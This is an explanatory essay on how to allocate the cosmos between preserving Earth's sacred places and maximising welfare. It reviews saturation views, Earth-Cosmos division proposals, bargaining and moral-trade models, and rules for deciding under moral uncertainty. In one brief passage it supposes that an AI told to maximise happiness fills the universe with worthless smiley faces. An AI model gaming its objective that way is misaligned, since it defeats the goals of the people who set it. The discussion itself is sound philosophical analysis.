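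Alternatively, she could subtract oppression from freedom before applying the limit. A million galaxies of slavery might exactly balance some number of free galaxies, and adding one more free solar system would raise the total from zero to half the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a small change could matter so much. They think separate limits are less implausible, especially if there is no limit on how bad things can get.

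### A ceiling for each kind of experience

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill from joint work with Tarsney, proposes a separate limit on the value of each type of experience instead of a single limit on total value. The proposal is meant to explain why a universe full of identical blissful minds seems impoverished. On this view, each good experience adds welfare to its own type and to similar types. The value of each type levels off as welfare accumulates, and the value of the world is the sum across all types.

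In a simplified version with nine types, each type can add at most 1 to a world's value. Copies of a single experience can count toward at most six types, so a world containing only these copies is worth less than 6 however many it has, while a varied world can approach 9.

This gives planners a reason to keep traditions going, since a pilgrim or a monk presumably has experiences that nobody else has. Livermore similarly suggests that diversity of experience can justify protecting endangered cultures on welfare grounds. The proposal also avoids part of the problem with other civilisations, because their experiences don't reduce the value that ours could add unless the two are very similar.

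But the view gives no weight to an empty temple, and counts a copy of a pilgrimage the same as the original if the pilgrims' experiences are the same. It also doesn't favour existing traditions over ones that nobody has invented yet. In his responses to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that a future with a wide variety of lives derived from human ones might still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, because it would leave out everything alien.

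The ceilings may also be too high to protect anything in the solar system. A type might need more than 10³⁶ copies to get halfway to its limit, according to one possibility raised in the draft. On the earlier figures, a Dyson swarm around the Sun could support about 10²⁶ lives of a hundred years each over a billion years. Value would still rise almost in proportion to the number of lives at that scale, so planners who had only the solar system would fill it with whatever kind of life produced the most welfare. Planners with 2 × 10²¹ stars would have a reason to add variety, but they would not need to put the pilgrims in the solar system.

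One reader objected that an infinite and varied universe would already contain every kind of experience infinitely many times, so nothing we did could add value. The draft anticipates this objection and suggests using infinitely small numbers, so that another good experience would still count as a very slight improvement. A term in the objective for Chartres Cathedral itself does not need infinitely small numbers, because an identical cathedral in a distant galaxy would not count as Chartres.

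### Values that do not fit a function

Moorhouse and MacAskill limit their analysis to views that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. These include completeness, which means that for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. They also include continuity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. For any view that satisfies all the axioms, we can assign each outcome a number so that the better of two prospects always has the higher expected value.

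People who think a festival and a clinic are incomparable reject completeness, the assumption that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Their values can sometimes still be measured, since the philosopher Erik Carlson has shown that some incomplete rankings allow us to say how many times better one thing is than another. Lexical priority, which puts one value absolutely before another, violates continuity. Suppose future A has the shrine and great happiness, B has the shrine and a little happiness, and C lacks the shrine. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. Someone who gives the shrine absolute priority thinks no gamble is, because any chance of C makes the gamble worse than B, and A for certain is better than B.

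People who believe in side constraints can still use a function to rank outcomes, but they have to keep the constraint outside it. If the function scored outcomes by how few graves are desecrated, desecrating one grave to stop other people from desecrating two would score higher than refusing.

Some people might refuse to say that any outcome is better than another. MacAskill suspects that even they would need some substitute for the idea of a better outcome, to explain why a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion slightly unhappy people. Similarly, a believer who will not put a number on the value of any holy place can presumably still say that losing all of them would be worse than losing one.

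## The proposal to preserve Earth and optimise the rest

People who want to keep the holy places and planners who want as much welfare as possible could compromise by leaving the Earth alone and optimising everything else, instead of agreeing on a single formula. Nearly everything that traditionalists want to protect is on or near the Earth, and anyone who values welfare in proportion to resources cares mostly about the other 2 × 10²¹ stars.

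### From planetary parks to a divided cosmos

The idea appeared in novels before academics proposed it. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, mention Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997), in which various kinds of humans keep the Earth while computerised minds live on hardware across the solar system. Among academics, they trace the idea to Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck, who in 2004 proposed "planetary parks", areas that people settling another planet would leave in their original state.

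Planetary parks would be small reserves on a world that settlers otherwise use. In 2014, Bostrom applied the same idea to the whole universe. According to Baum and Owe, he considered using AI to turn almost all the matter within reach into hedonium, while keeping the Milky Way for humans and other life from Earth. He favoured this as a compromise in which each side would give up very little.

Baum and Owe introduce their own version with a genie that will grant humanity one wish. It can do anything physically possible with the part of the universe we can reach, but it is incapable of moral reasoning, so we cannot ask it to do whatever is right. If we wish for as much welfare as possible, the genie might replace us, because humans are a product of evolution and are probably not the best way to arrange matter for welfare, or for most other moral goals. Baum and Owe find it hard to say whether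 we should accept a replacement that is better in every morally relevant respect if all humans would die, because it seems good to improve things but terrible to lose everyone and everything we know.

Their answer, the Earth-Cosmos Binary, is to preserve the Earth and some of its surroundings for existing kinds of life and radically optimise the rest. They leave open where the boundary should be, what to optimise for beyond it, and what people should do inside it. In *Publications*, Baum lists a 2026 paper with the same title, which he published alone in the journal *Futures*, and describes it as a rough proposal.

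Where the boundary lies matters a great deal to some traditions. If the preserve ended at the top of the atmosphere, planners could dismantle the Moon, which the Navajo hold sacred. If it ended at the edge of the solar system, they could surround the nearby stars with collectors and darken the night sky, which people have used for thousands of years to navigate and to date their festivals. Bostrom's larger preserve would keep every star visible without a telescope.

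### How little each side gives up

Baum and Owe think the division is attractive mainly because neither side has to sacrifice much. The optimisers would lose about one star in 2 × 10²¹ if the solar system were preserved, or one galaxy in 20 billion if the Milky Way were. The inhabitants of the preserve would give up the chance to spread through the universe, but humanity has so far sent only five probes on paths out of the solar system.

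These fractions will not satisfy someone who thinks we should do as much good as possible, because she compares absolute amounts of welfare. Baum and Owe accept the logic of this objection and compare it to the view that, if natural ecosystems matter because they are rich and complex, it may be better to turn a desert into a forest than to preserve the desert. They still favour the compromise, but admit that they cannot definitively reject full optimisation.

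They also suggest that the division might be the best possible outcome as well as a fair one. The value of preservation may be large but finite, and highest on Earth because of its life. Preservation could then outweigh optimisation on Earth but nowhere else. For that to be true, though, preserving the solar system would have to be worth more than all the welfare that a Dyson swarm around the Sun could produce.

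Their political argument requires less of the optimisers. People may fight over what to do with the universe, and the world had about 13,400 nuclear weapons in 2020. If a war ended civilisation, the optimisers would get no stars at all. If they value all stars equally, they should give up the solar system even if doing so reduced the chance of such a war by only one part in a billion billion. A compromise could also be fairer, since nobody making the decision would have to accept something they object to. Baum and Owe add that this fairness has limits, because most of the beings the decision affects will not exist when people make it.

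Optimisation might also go wrong. An AI told to maximise happiness might fill the universe with smiley faces, which could be worthless. A preserved Earth would then still have some value, provided the failure did not spread to it. Dividing the universe also hedges against uncertainty about which values are right.

Optimised beings could instead live among existing people and animals. They might solve problems on Earth, and might enjoy having us as pets or historical specimens. Baum and Owe reply that such beings would probably enjoy the Earth more as a wildlife reserve, but this assumes that we know a good deal about their tastes. A better reason for keeping them apart is that many customs depend on a community being able to run its own affairs, which would be difficult with vastly more capable neighbours.

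Baum and Owe also leave the problem of infinite value unsolved. If the future could contain infinite value, adding or removing a finite amount would not change the total. Simply adding up value would then give no reason to prefer either a divided universe or a fully optimised one.

### Leaving the whole cosmos alone

Some people would object to optimising anything beyond Earth. Baum and Owe cite the philosopher Holmes Rolston, who finds moral value in natural processes even where there is no life, because those processes created everything in the universe, including us. Stars will form and die whatever we do, so preserving the cosmos would mean letting it change without rapid interference from a civilisation that began on Earth. Other writers add that we would be imposing local standards on places where they may not apply.

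Baum and Owe are sceptical. They note that almost nobody thinks it would be good to turn the Earth into another dead planet, and conclude that living planets are much better than dead ones and that it would be good to convert dead planets into Earths. But a preservationist can agree that living planets are better and still object to converting dead ones, as Cohen accepted that the new statue was better than the old one but still objected to replacing it.

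Cohen's principle applies only to things that are already valuable. Saturn's rings might qualify, but it is harder to believe that each of 2 × 10²¹ stars deserves protection for its own sake. Leaving several thousand galaxies untouched could satisfy someone who values natural processes in general, but not someone who thinks that humans have no right to remake any galaxy. No way of dividing the universe would suit both that person and the optimisers.

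### Several preserves and several optima

Baum and Owe also describe more complicated divisions. In one, called Indigenous Cosmic Cheese, the optimised universe has holes, like Swiss cheese. The Earth is one hole, and the others protect alien life or other places of special importance. All humans are indigenous to the Earth, and aliens would be indigenous to their own worlds. Baum and Owe hope humanity will not repeat in space what colonisers did to indigenous peoples on Earth.

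Another design divides the optimised region among groups with different values. Hedonists might get one share, and admirers of freedom or biodiversity might get others. The groups would not have to agree on what is valuable, but they would have to agree on the size of the shares, which need not be equal. A share could presumably also go to people who want to leave their galaxies wild.

A third design covers the case where the optimisers fill a region around the Earth with the best arrangement they know, then find a better one as they expand. They could go back and replace the first arrangement, but that raises the same question as replacing humans. Baum and Owe suggest leaving it in place and using the new arrangement further out, which could eventually produce many rings around the Earth.

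Whether these rings are worth keeping depends on what they contain. If the first ring is full of people with friends and plans, they have the same complaint against being replaced as we do. The case for keeping it is weak if it contains only moments of bliss, because Nebel seems right that we have no reason to keep a pleasant sensation when a slightly better one could replace it.

Baum and Owe also ask why the values used in distant regions should come from Earth. Optimisers might later meet aliens whose values are better than ours. They could then adopt the aliens' values everywhere outside the preserves, or share the region with the aliens. Unless the aliens were strong enough to take the territory, either option would require our descendants to give it up willingly for values they may not understand.

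### Stratified utopia

*Stratified Utopia*, an essay posted on the online forum LessWrong in October 2025, extends the division to ten concentric levels around the Earth. The innermost is much like the present world, but without extreme poverty or factory farming, and people still drive to school and go to parties at the weekend. Further out, people live for centuries, redesign their bodies or live in simulations. The outermost levels are optimised for welfare, or their matter is arranged according to values that nobody alive today would recognise.

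The essay calls values that fit near the centre "mundane" and those that fit further out "exotic". Mundane values need only modest resources, concern mainly the near future, and attach to physical things rather than simulations. Exotic values grow with resources and give distant times equal weight. The essay gives religious attachments to Jerusalem, Mecca and the Ganges as examples of values that depend on a location and cannot grow to fill a galaxy.

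Part of the appeal is that nobody looking at this future would mourn what it had destroyed, though the author grants that contested sites such as the Temple Mount are an exception. The author also prefers dividing space to dividing time, because if traditional communities had the whole universe for a million years and then had to hand it over, every sacred site would eventually be lost.

The author thinks this future is attractive but unlikely, and estimates its probability from four premises.

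| Premise | What has to happen | How it could fail | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient allocation | Resources go to the values that care most about them | Humanity dies out first, or conflict produces what people most dislike | 75% |
| Value composition | Mundane and exotic values have similar influence | One set of values dominates | 50% |
| Resource compatibility | The two still want different resources | Mundane values start to want distant galaxies too | 45% |
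| Persistence | The division lasts | Nobody can enforce it, or attack is easier than defence | 30% |

Multiplying these gives 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.30, or about 5 per cent. In a later comment the author gives a range of 5 to 10 per cent. These are one person's rough guesses, and multiplying them makes sense only if each one assumes that the earlier premises hold. The result also doesn't estimate whether the Earth will survive. For example, if mundane values dominated everywhere, the second premise would fail, but the temples might be safe.

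The third premise is especially important for traditions. The author considers whether people might want galaxies to outdo their neighbours, and replies that status depends more on owning scarce things, and that land near the Earth would be much scarcer than distant stars. Competition between groups is harder to dismiss. The economist Robin Hanson expects groups that plan for the distant future to eventually outcompete those that don't. If he is right, a community content with one valley might keep it only as long as more ambitious groups allow.

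The author expects markets, war and negotiation to produce roughly the same division, because each side will spend the most on what it cares about most. One reader thought war was more likely to leave a single winner in control of everything. The reader also objected that the essay starts with an appealing future and then looks for ways to reach it, and the author agreed that this was a fair criticism.

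### A bargain over near and far resources

*Stratified Utopia* includes a small model of the negotiation. Call the two sides traditionalists and maximisers. Let x be the share of near resources that goes to the maximisers, and y their share of far resources. The utilities are:

- Traditionalists: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)
- Maximisers: x + 100y

Traditionalists care a hundred times as much about near resources as about far ones, and maximisers the reverse.

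| Division | x | y | Traditionalists | Maximisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Full separation | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Each side gets the wrong region | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximisers take everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 101 |

If the two sides start from an equal split, full separation nearly doubles what each gets. Under a standard theory of bargaining, due to John Nash, the solution is the division with the highest product of the two sides' gains over what each would have without an agreement. Full separation is that division here. It gives each side a gain of 49.5, for a product of about 2,450. If the maximisers also received a tenth of the near resources, their gain would rise only to 49.6 while the other side's fell to 39.5, and the product would fall to about 1,959.

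But this result depends on the starting point. If the maximisers can already take the whole universe, they would get 101 without an agreement and only 100 from separation. Any other division would also give them less than 101. The traditionalists would gain 100 from keeping the Earth, but they own nothing they could trade for it. They would have to offer something from outside the model, such as useful knowledge or a promise not to resist.

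Suppose the alternative to a deal is a winner-takes-all fight that the maximisers have a 99 per cent chance of winning. If winning gives them a utility of 101, their expected utility from fighting is 0.99 × 101 = 99.99, slightly less than the 100 they would get from separation. They should therefore accept the deal even if the fight would destroy nothing.

With realistic numbers of stars, the traditionalists need even less power. If the maximisers value every star equally, the whole Milky Way is worth only one 20-billionth of the total to them. They should give it up if doing so avoids a fight that they have a one in a billion chance of losing. But the argument fails if the traditionalists are completely helpless, because the maximisers then have no chance of losing and only their own moral beliefs can save the Earth.

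For the maximisers, sparing the Earth may also mean losing more than the value of its matter. A free civilisation in the solar system might one day build weapons or break the agreement. If leaving it alone created even a one in a trillion chance that the maximisers would lose the universe, their expected loss would be two billion stars. They might then agree to spare the temples only if they could watch the inhabitants closely and keep them from leaving, so the temples could survive but their worshippers would be much less free.

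### Moral trade between regions

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar arrangement as a moral trade, meaning an exchange that people make at least partly because they think it improves the world. Most people might turn the Milky Way into the common-sense utopia they want, while a smaller group of utilitarians filled the other galaxies. Each group would get a future almost as good as it could imagine.

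They compare the utilitarians to a millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can acquire most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. Likewise, people who care about the Earth can trade distant galaxies for secure control of nearby places, if they begin with a reasonable share of the galaxies.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make such agreements easier to find and enforce, but they also think the timing of the bargaining matters. Early on, people with modest wants might be satisfied by goods that use few resources on a cosmic scale. Once they are rich and have those goods, they may start to want things that require ever more resources, which would make them much harder to satisfy.

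Trade achieves less when groups want similar things. Two faiths that each want to fill the universe with worshippers of their own god have little to offer each other, because neither can use a galaxy devoted to the other's god. Either faith could probably make a better deal with environmentalists.

Being able to bargain also gives people a reason to make threats. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her resources. A community attached to a particular shrine seems especially vulnerable, because it cannot protect itself by building another elsewhere. Even if it always gives in, it may end up with much less than if nobody could make such threats.

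### Paying for Earth together

A group that controls the solar system might agree to spare it in return for payment, but no single person may care enough to pay. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses this kind of problem. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Everyone who wants it benefits once it exists, including those who did not pay.

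In the article's main example, a million people each own a galaxy. They can fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Suppose each person gets 1,000 units of value from a galaxy of simulations of herself and 1 unit from any galaxy of flourishing civilisations.

- If everyone chooses simulations, each person gets 1,000.
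- If everyone chooses flourishing civilisations, each person gets 1,000,000.
- If one person chooses simulations while everyone else chooses flourishing civilisations, she gets 1,000 + 999,999 = 1,000,999.

Everyone would be a thousand times better off under an agreement, but each person would do slightly better by breaking it. Governments usually solve this with taxes. Forethought is less sure that voluntary contracts would work, because people might even alter their own minds so that they no longer cared about the shared good and had no reason to pay for it. A dictator who owned all one million galaxies would choose simulations, so the article recommends distributing power widely while keeping a government that can collect contributions.

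Small contributions from many owners could provide the side payment missing from the bargain between traditionalists and maximisers. Suppose the group in control of the solar system would leave it alone in exchange for 100 stars, and each of the million owners would give a thousandth of a star's output to see the Earth preserved. No owner would pay the full price alone, but together they would offer the equivalent of 1,000 stars. This would not work if the maximisers already controlled everything, because other people would have nothing to offer.

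Coordination of this kind favours causes with many supporters, such as preserving the Pyramids, over causes with few, such as preserving a village chapel. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a unit of resources spent on herself at 1, on her nation at 0.01 and on something everyone values at 0.0001. She does better by cooperating with a billion compatriots (a billion × 0.01 = 10 million) than with ten billion people worldwide (ten billion × 0.0001 = 1 million). If only a thousand people revere a shrine and each values a unit spent on it at 0.01, their cooperation is worth just 10 to each of them, so they would do better to give up the shrine and join the worldwide project.

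The method also depends on whether people spend more on moral causes when their money would achieve more. Forethought points out that people today rarely give a larger share of their income to charity when they learn that their money would do more good than they thought. If future owners also set aside a fixed share for moral causes, an agreement would not make them spend more on the Earth.

### Values that reach everywhere

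Writers at Forethought give vast nature preserves in space as an example of a shared goal that people might fund but that they consider worthless. They would prefer people to spend the resources on personal consumption, which they think has at least a little value. An environmentalist who wants most galaxies left wild would be disappointed by a deal that protected only the Earth. She thinks the outcome gets better as more galaxies stay wild, so she is competing with the hedonists for the same galaxies.

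One reader of *Stratified Utopia* imagined somebody who sees wild nature as full of horrible suffering, and somebody else who thinks life in an environment managed entirely by AI would be torture. Neither could accept the other's plan for Earth. The essay's author replied that people who worry about animal suffering usually care about the total amount, so they should care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. They might tolerate a wild Earth in exchange for a guarantee that nobody would create suffering anywhere else.

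The proposal seems good for someone who adds up suffering across the universe, but it would not satisfy someone who cares about the animals on Earth the way a pilgrim cares about her mountain. The author admits having no good answer for people who would find any suffering on Earth intolerable, but thinks they are rare. Milder versions of the attitude are probably common, since many people who never think about other galaxies would stop a fox from dying slowly in their garden.

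Traditions can have universal aims too. A missionary religion may want every being to hear its message. Its members might still accept the division as better than losing the Earth as well, but giving up the rest of the universe would be a loss to them.

Freedom fits the compromise even less well. Someone who loves Chartres can have nearly everything she wants if the Earth is safe, but someone who believes in freedom has as much reason to oppose slavery around a distant star as slavery next door. She would want the agreement to forbid it in every region, including those that belong to the maximisers.

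## Choosing while unsure which values are right

The groups in these bargains know what they value, but a planner who has followed the arguments about temples and welfare may be less sure. She may think that sacred places probably matter apart from welfare, but that the welfarists could still be right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and it can persist even after she has learned every relevant empirical fact.

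MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. The planner multiplies this by her credence in the theory, meaning how likely she thinks it is to be true, and adds up the results:

EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + …

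She then chooses the option with the highest total, much as she would if she were unsure about the weather. She can assign probabilities to basic moral theories even if each is either necessarily true or necessarily false. The 1,000th digit of π is not a matter of chance either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7.

### Ten per cent against ninety

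Suppose the planner has 10 per cent credence in welfarism, which assigns 10³⁰ units of value to converting the solar system, and 90 per cent credence in a preservation view, which assigns 1,000 units to keeping it as it is.

| Option | Welfarism (10%) | Preservation (90%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert | 10³⁰ | 0 | 10²⁹ |
| Keep | 0 | 1,000 | 900 |

If she takes the numbers at face value, conversion is the better choice, and would be even if her credence in welfarism were one in a billion billion.

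This calculation assumes that a unit means the same thing in both theories. Philosophers call this an intertheoretic comparison, and it needs a justification. If we multiply all of a theory's numbers by a thousand, it still ranks every option and gamble in the same order. We can therefore use the figure of 10³⁰ to compare conversion with other options under welfarism, but not to compare it with anything under the preservation view.

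Even closely related theories may lack a common unit. Prioritarianism resembles utilitarianism but gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose it values a life at the square root of its length. Nine more years for someone aged 16 are then worth 1 unit (√25 − √16), while utilitarianism values them at 9. If we assume the two theories value this benefit equally, one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If we instead assume they value nine more years for someone aged 64 equally, one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones.

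### Putting the theories on one scale

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as equally large on every theory. With our two options, each theory then gives 1 to the option it prefers and 0 to the other. Weighted by the probability of each theory, keeping the solar system scores 0.9 and converting it scores 0.1, so the rule favors preservation. When two theories disagree about two options, this rule always follows the more probable theory, however much seems to be at stake.

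The margin becomes enormous if the range covers every use of the cosmos. Converting all 2 × 10²¹ stars would be worth 2 × 10⁵¹ units on welfarism, so one solar system accounts for 5 × 10⁻²² of welfarism's range. If the preservation view concerns nothing outside the solar system, its whole range depends on what happens there. Keeping the solar system then scores 0.9 and converting it scores 5 × 10⁻²³. Keeping it would score higher even if the planner's credence in preservation were one in a billion billion. But if every untouched star mattered as much as our own on the preservation view, the solar system would account for the same tiny share of that view's range, and the ratio would return to nine to one.

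Giving every theory the same range between its best and worst outcomes can also give one theory too much influence. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a woman with 1 per cent credence that lying is absolutely wrong and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from saving ten billion lives to forcing ten billion people to live in agony. The absolutist scale has only two levels, so equal ranges make one lie as bad as condemning ten billion people to agony. It would then be wrong for her to lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family. A view that only sorts plans into those that desecrate holy places and those that don't would have the same undue influence.

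MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer to equalise the variance of the theories' scores. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. To equalise it, the planner divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, before combining them. One argument for this is that a theory that scores all options equally has no influence on the choice, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory's scores are from being equal.

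Equalising variances and equalising ranges always give the same answer when there are two options, but they can differ when there are more. Suppose there are ten plans for the solar system. On welfarism, full conversion scores 1 and the others score about 0, so the standard deviation is 0.3. On the preservation view, the five plans that spare the holy places score 1 and the rest score 0, so the standard deviation is 0.5. With a credence of 0.1 in welfarism and 0.9 in the preservation view, conversion gets 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, and a plan that spares the holy places gets 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

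If we add 990 plans that are useless to a welfarist, half of which spare the holy places, the standard deviation on welfarism falls to about 0.032. Conversion then scores about 3.2 and wins, even though nothing about conversion or the holy places has changed.

MacAskill and colleagues would give each plan a size based on how much of the space of possible plans it takes up. Listing minor variants of a plan separately would then not change the result, but the planner would have to defend the sizes. In this example, conversion wins if it takes up less than about 0.3 per cent of the space.

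She also has to decide which plans to include. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively include only those available in the decision at hand, partly because nobody can survey every conceivable option. They accept that removing a plan she would never choose can then change which of the others she should choose.

The result may also depend on how she divides up her decisions. Suppose that, on the preservation view, keeping the solar system is worth 1,000 units and leaving all the other stars alone is worth 1 unit in total. If she decides about the whole cosmos at once, converting the other stars loses only about a thousandth of the range on that view, so she should keep the solar system and convert the rest. But if she decides star by star, the tiny preference for leaving each star alone makes up the whole range for that decision. The preservation view then determines every choice, and she leaves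 the entire universe untouched. Anyone who recommends rescaling therefore has to explain why one way of framing the choice is right.

### Following the most probable theory

The planner could avoid comparing stakes by following the single theory she finds most probable. In our case, she would keep the solar system. But this result depends on how she counts theories. She may realise that the preservation view is really ten views, each giving a different reason why holy places matter, such as their age or what happened there. If she gives each of these 9 per cent credence and welfarism 10 per cent, welfarism becomes the most probable theory. She would then convert the solar system while 90 per cent sure that this was wrong. Newberry and Ord (2021) make the same objection in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, using ten versions of utilitarianism and one of egoism.

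Choosing the option most likely to be permissible avoids the counting problem but ignores how much is at stake. It can also rule out sensible compromises. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a woman is evenly split on whether chimpanzee welfare matters. One option is extremely wrong if it does, another is extremely wrong if it doesn't, and a third is slightly wrong either way. She should presumably take the third, even though she is certain it is wrong.

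### An imaginary parliament, and a bargain

Bostrom (2009) suggested a different approach, as a metaphor that he did not think was exactly correct. The planner imagines a parliament in which delegates represent the theories in proportion to her credence in each. In our case, the parliament has 90 preservationists and 10 welfarists. Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates first negotiate and then vote, and that each option gets a chance of winning equal to its share of the vote.

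This stops a majority from ignoring a minority. But if the only options are to keep or convert the solar system, the delegates have nothing to trade, and every holy place faces a one in ten chance of destruction. If the delegates are also deciding what to do with distant stars, the preservationists can offer those for conversion instead.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the vote with a version of Nash's bargaining solution. The planner chooses the option, or lottery over options, that maximises

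(u₁ − d₁)^0.1 × (u₂ − d₂)^0.9

where u₁ and u₂ are its values on welfarism and on the preservation view, and d₁ and d₂ are the values of having no agreement. As with any product, a change of units leaves the ranking the same, so she does not need a common unit.

She needs to choose d₁ and d₂ because no actual outcome follows when two theories fail to agree. If she uses the worst outcome on each theory, the solution is a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of conversion. (With a chance q of conversion, the product is q^0.1 × (1 − q)^0.9, which is largest at q = 0.1.) If she uses leaving things as they are, then on the preservation view any chance of conversion is worse than no agreement, so the solution leaves the solar system unconverted. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt at first tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior to at least one form of expected choiceworthiness, but in the version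 they published later, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call the question open.

Others propose dividing resources among moral theories according to one's credence in each. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor torn between global health and future generations, who might split her money 60 to 40. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) describes imagined representatives of each theory who receive such shares and then use them to bargain.

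### Whether these methods divide the cosmos

According to *Stratified Utopia*, maximising expected choiceworthiness, bargaining, holding a moral parliament and trading in a moral marketplace all lead to dividing the cosmos, but following a favourite theory or option does not. We can test this by giving the planner the same credences and letting her decide about every star at once. The table assumes that the delegates make any deal that benefits both sides, and that bargaining starts from the worst outcomes.

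| Method | If the preservation view concerns only the solar system | If it values every untouched star equally |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness at face value | Convert everything | Convert everything |
| Expected choiceworthiness with equal ranges | Keep the solar system, convert the rest | Leave everything alone |
| Favourite theory | Keep the solar system, with no verdict on the rest | Leave everything alone |
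| Parliament | Keep the solar system, convert the rest | Convert a tenth, or take a 10% chance of converting everything |
| Bargaining | Keep the solar system, convert the rest | Convert a tenth, or take a 10% chance of converting everything |

Dividing the cosmos is an excellent hedge if the preservation view concerns only the solar system. With equal ranges, division scores almost 1, compared with 0.9 for leaving everything alone and 0.1 for converting everything. Following the most probable theory can also lead to division. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend a version of this approach that breaks ties by turning to the next most probable theory, and on the preservation view it doesn't matter what happens to the other stars. But the essay's own example gives 51 per cent credence to values that favour using every star, so following the most probable theory would mean converting the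 Earth as well.

The claim about expected choiceworthiness fails if the two theories share a unit and the numbers are taken at face value. The solar system is then worth 10²⁹ if converted and 900 if kept, regardless of what happens elsewhere. *Stratified Utopia* avoids this result only by rescaling the theories.

Rescaling is not enough if both theories concern the same stars. Converting a star then loses nine times as much expected choiceworthiness as it gains, so the planner should leave every star alone. Bargaining would still assign a tenth of the stars to welfarism, but not necessarily the distant ones.

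### Theories that take over the calculation

If an act is infinitely wrong according to one theory, even a tiny credence in that theory outweighs any finite benefit. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who could save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism but has 1 per cent credence that lying is infinitely wrong. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is then minus infinity, as it would be at any credence above zero. Similarly, the slightest credence that destroying a shrine is infinitely wrong would rule out converting the solar system for a planner who maximises expected choiceworthiness. If the planner also has a slight credence that failing to create happy beings is infinitely wrong, both options come out at minus infinity, and the planner cannot use expected choiceworthiness to choose between them.

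She could avoid the problem by giving such theories no credence, but that seems overconfident, since serious philosophers have defended absolute prohibitions. MacAskill and colleagues point out that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, for example if there is a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven. They expect one solution to work for both, but they don't think anyone has found a fully satisfactory one.

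They also suggest two remedies specific to moral theories. One is to treat an absolute prohibition as a ranking of options that doesn't measure how much worse one is than another. The planner can then use the Borda rule, which scores each option by the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. She weights these scores by her credence in each theory, so a theory with 1 per cent credence has little influence. An absolutist may reply that this leaves out the theory's main point, that no gain in welfare could justify the act.

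The other remedy is to doubt the comparison between the theories. If we match Doug's absolutism and utilitarianism at the value of a life, the lie is infinitely worse on absolutism than anything at stake on utilitarianism. If we match them at the wrongness of a lie, saving lives is infinitely more important on utilitarianism than on absolutism. In the worked example, Doug should lie if his credence in utilitarianism matched in this second way is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism.

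Incomparable values can also prevent the calculation from ranking the options. Suppose someone is 99.99 per cent sure of utilitarianism and has 0.01 per cent credence that one person's welfare is never comparable with another's. She can save a hundred lives or cure a different person's headache, which are worth 1,000,000 and 1 on utilitarianism. A natural way to handle the incomparability is to try every set of values consistent with it, and to rank one option higher only if it has the higher expected value on every set. But one consistent set gives saving the lives a value of 1 and curing the headache a value of a trillion. Even at 0.01 per cent credence, that trillion adds 100 million to the expected value of curing the headache, far more than the total for saving the lives. Other sets favour saving the lives, so neither option ranks higher, although she is almost certain that she should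 save the lives.

A planner with a slight credence that tradition and welfare are never comparable would be stuck in the same way when choosing between the festival and the clinic. To fix this, MacAskill and colleagues rescale each set of numbers to the same variance as utilitarianism before combining them. Saving the hundred lives is then the best option on every set.

### Whether a theory can deserve a fair hearing

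A convinced welfarist could object that if the conversion really matters 10²⁷ times as much as the temples, shrinking that number to give the preservation view an equal say misstates what is at stake. Following the philosopher Andrew Sepielli, MacAskill and colleagues agree that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. They defend equal variances only when there is no fact about how the theories' stakes compare, and so no correct number for the rescaling to distort.

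They would not rescale the stakes of theories that clearly share a unit. Suppose one utilitarian counts only humans, while another also counts animals, each at half the value of a human. A world with 100 humans and 800 animals scores 100 on the first view and 500 on the second. Giving the theories equal ranges would cut the value of the humans on the second view from 100 to 20, although the two utilitarians agree on how much humans count.

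Welfarism and the preservation view could share a unit too. Suppose a healthy year for someone now alive is worth 1 on both views, while on the preservation view the holy places are worth 1,000 such years and creating new beings is worth nothing. The original figures are then in the same unit, and conversion scores 10²⁹ against 900 for preservation. To resist this result, a defender of the holy places would have to dispute the credences, the value of 1,000, or the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

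The planner's beliefs about how to weigh the two values can also settle whether the theories are comparable. If she is sure how she would trade holy places against welfare if both mattered, she can use that rate to compare a theory on which only holy places matter with one on which only welfare matters. If she is sure that the two values would be incomparable, it seems reasonable to treat the theories as incomparable too, and rescaling them then does not override any known stakes.

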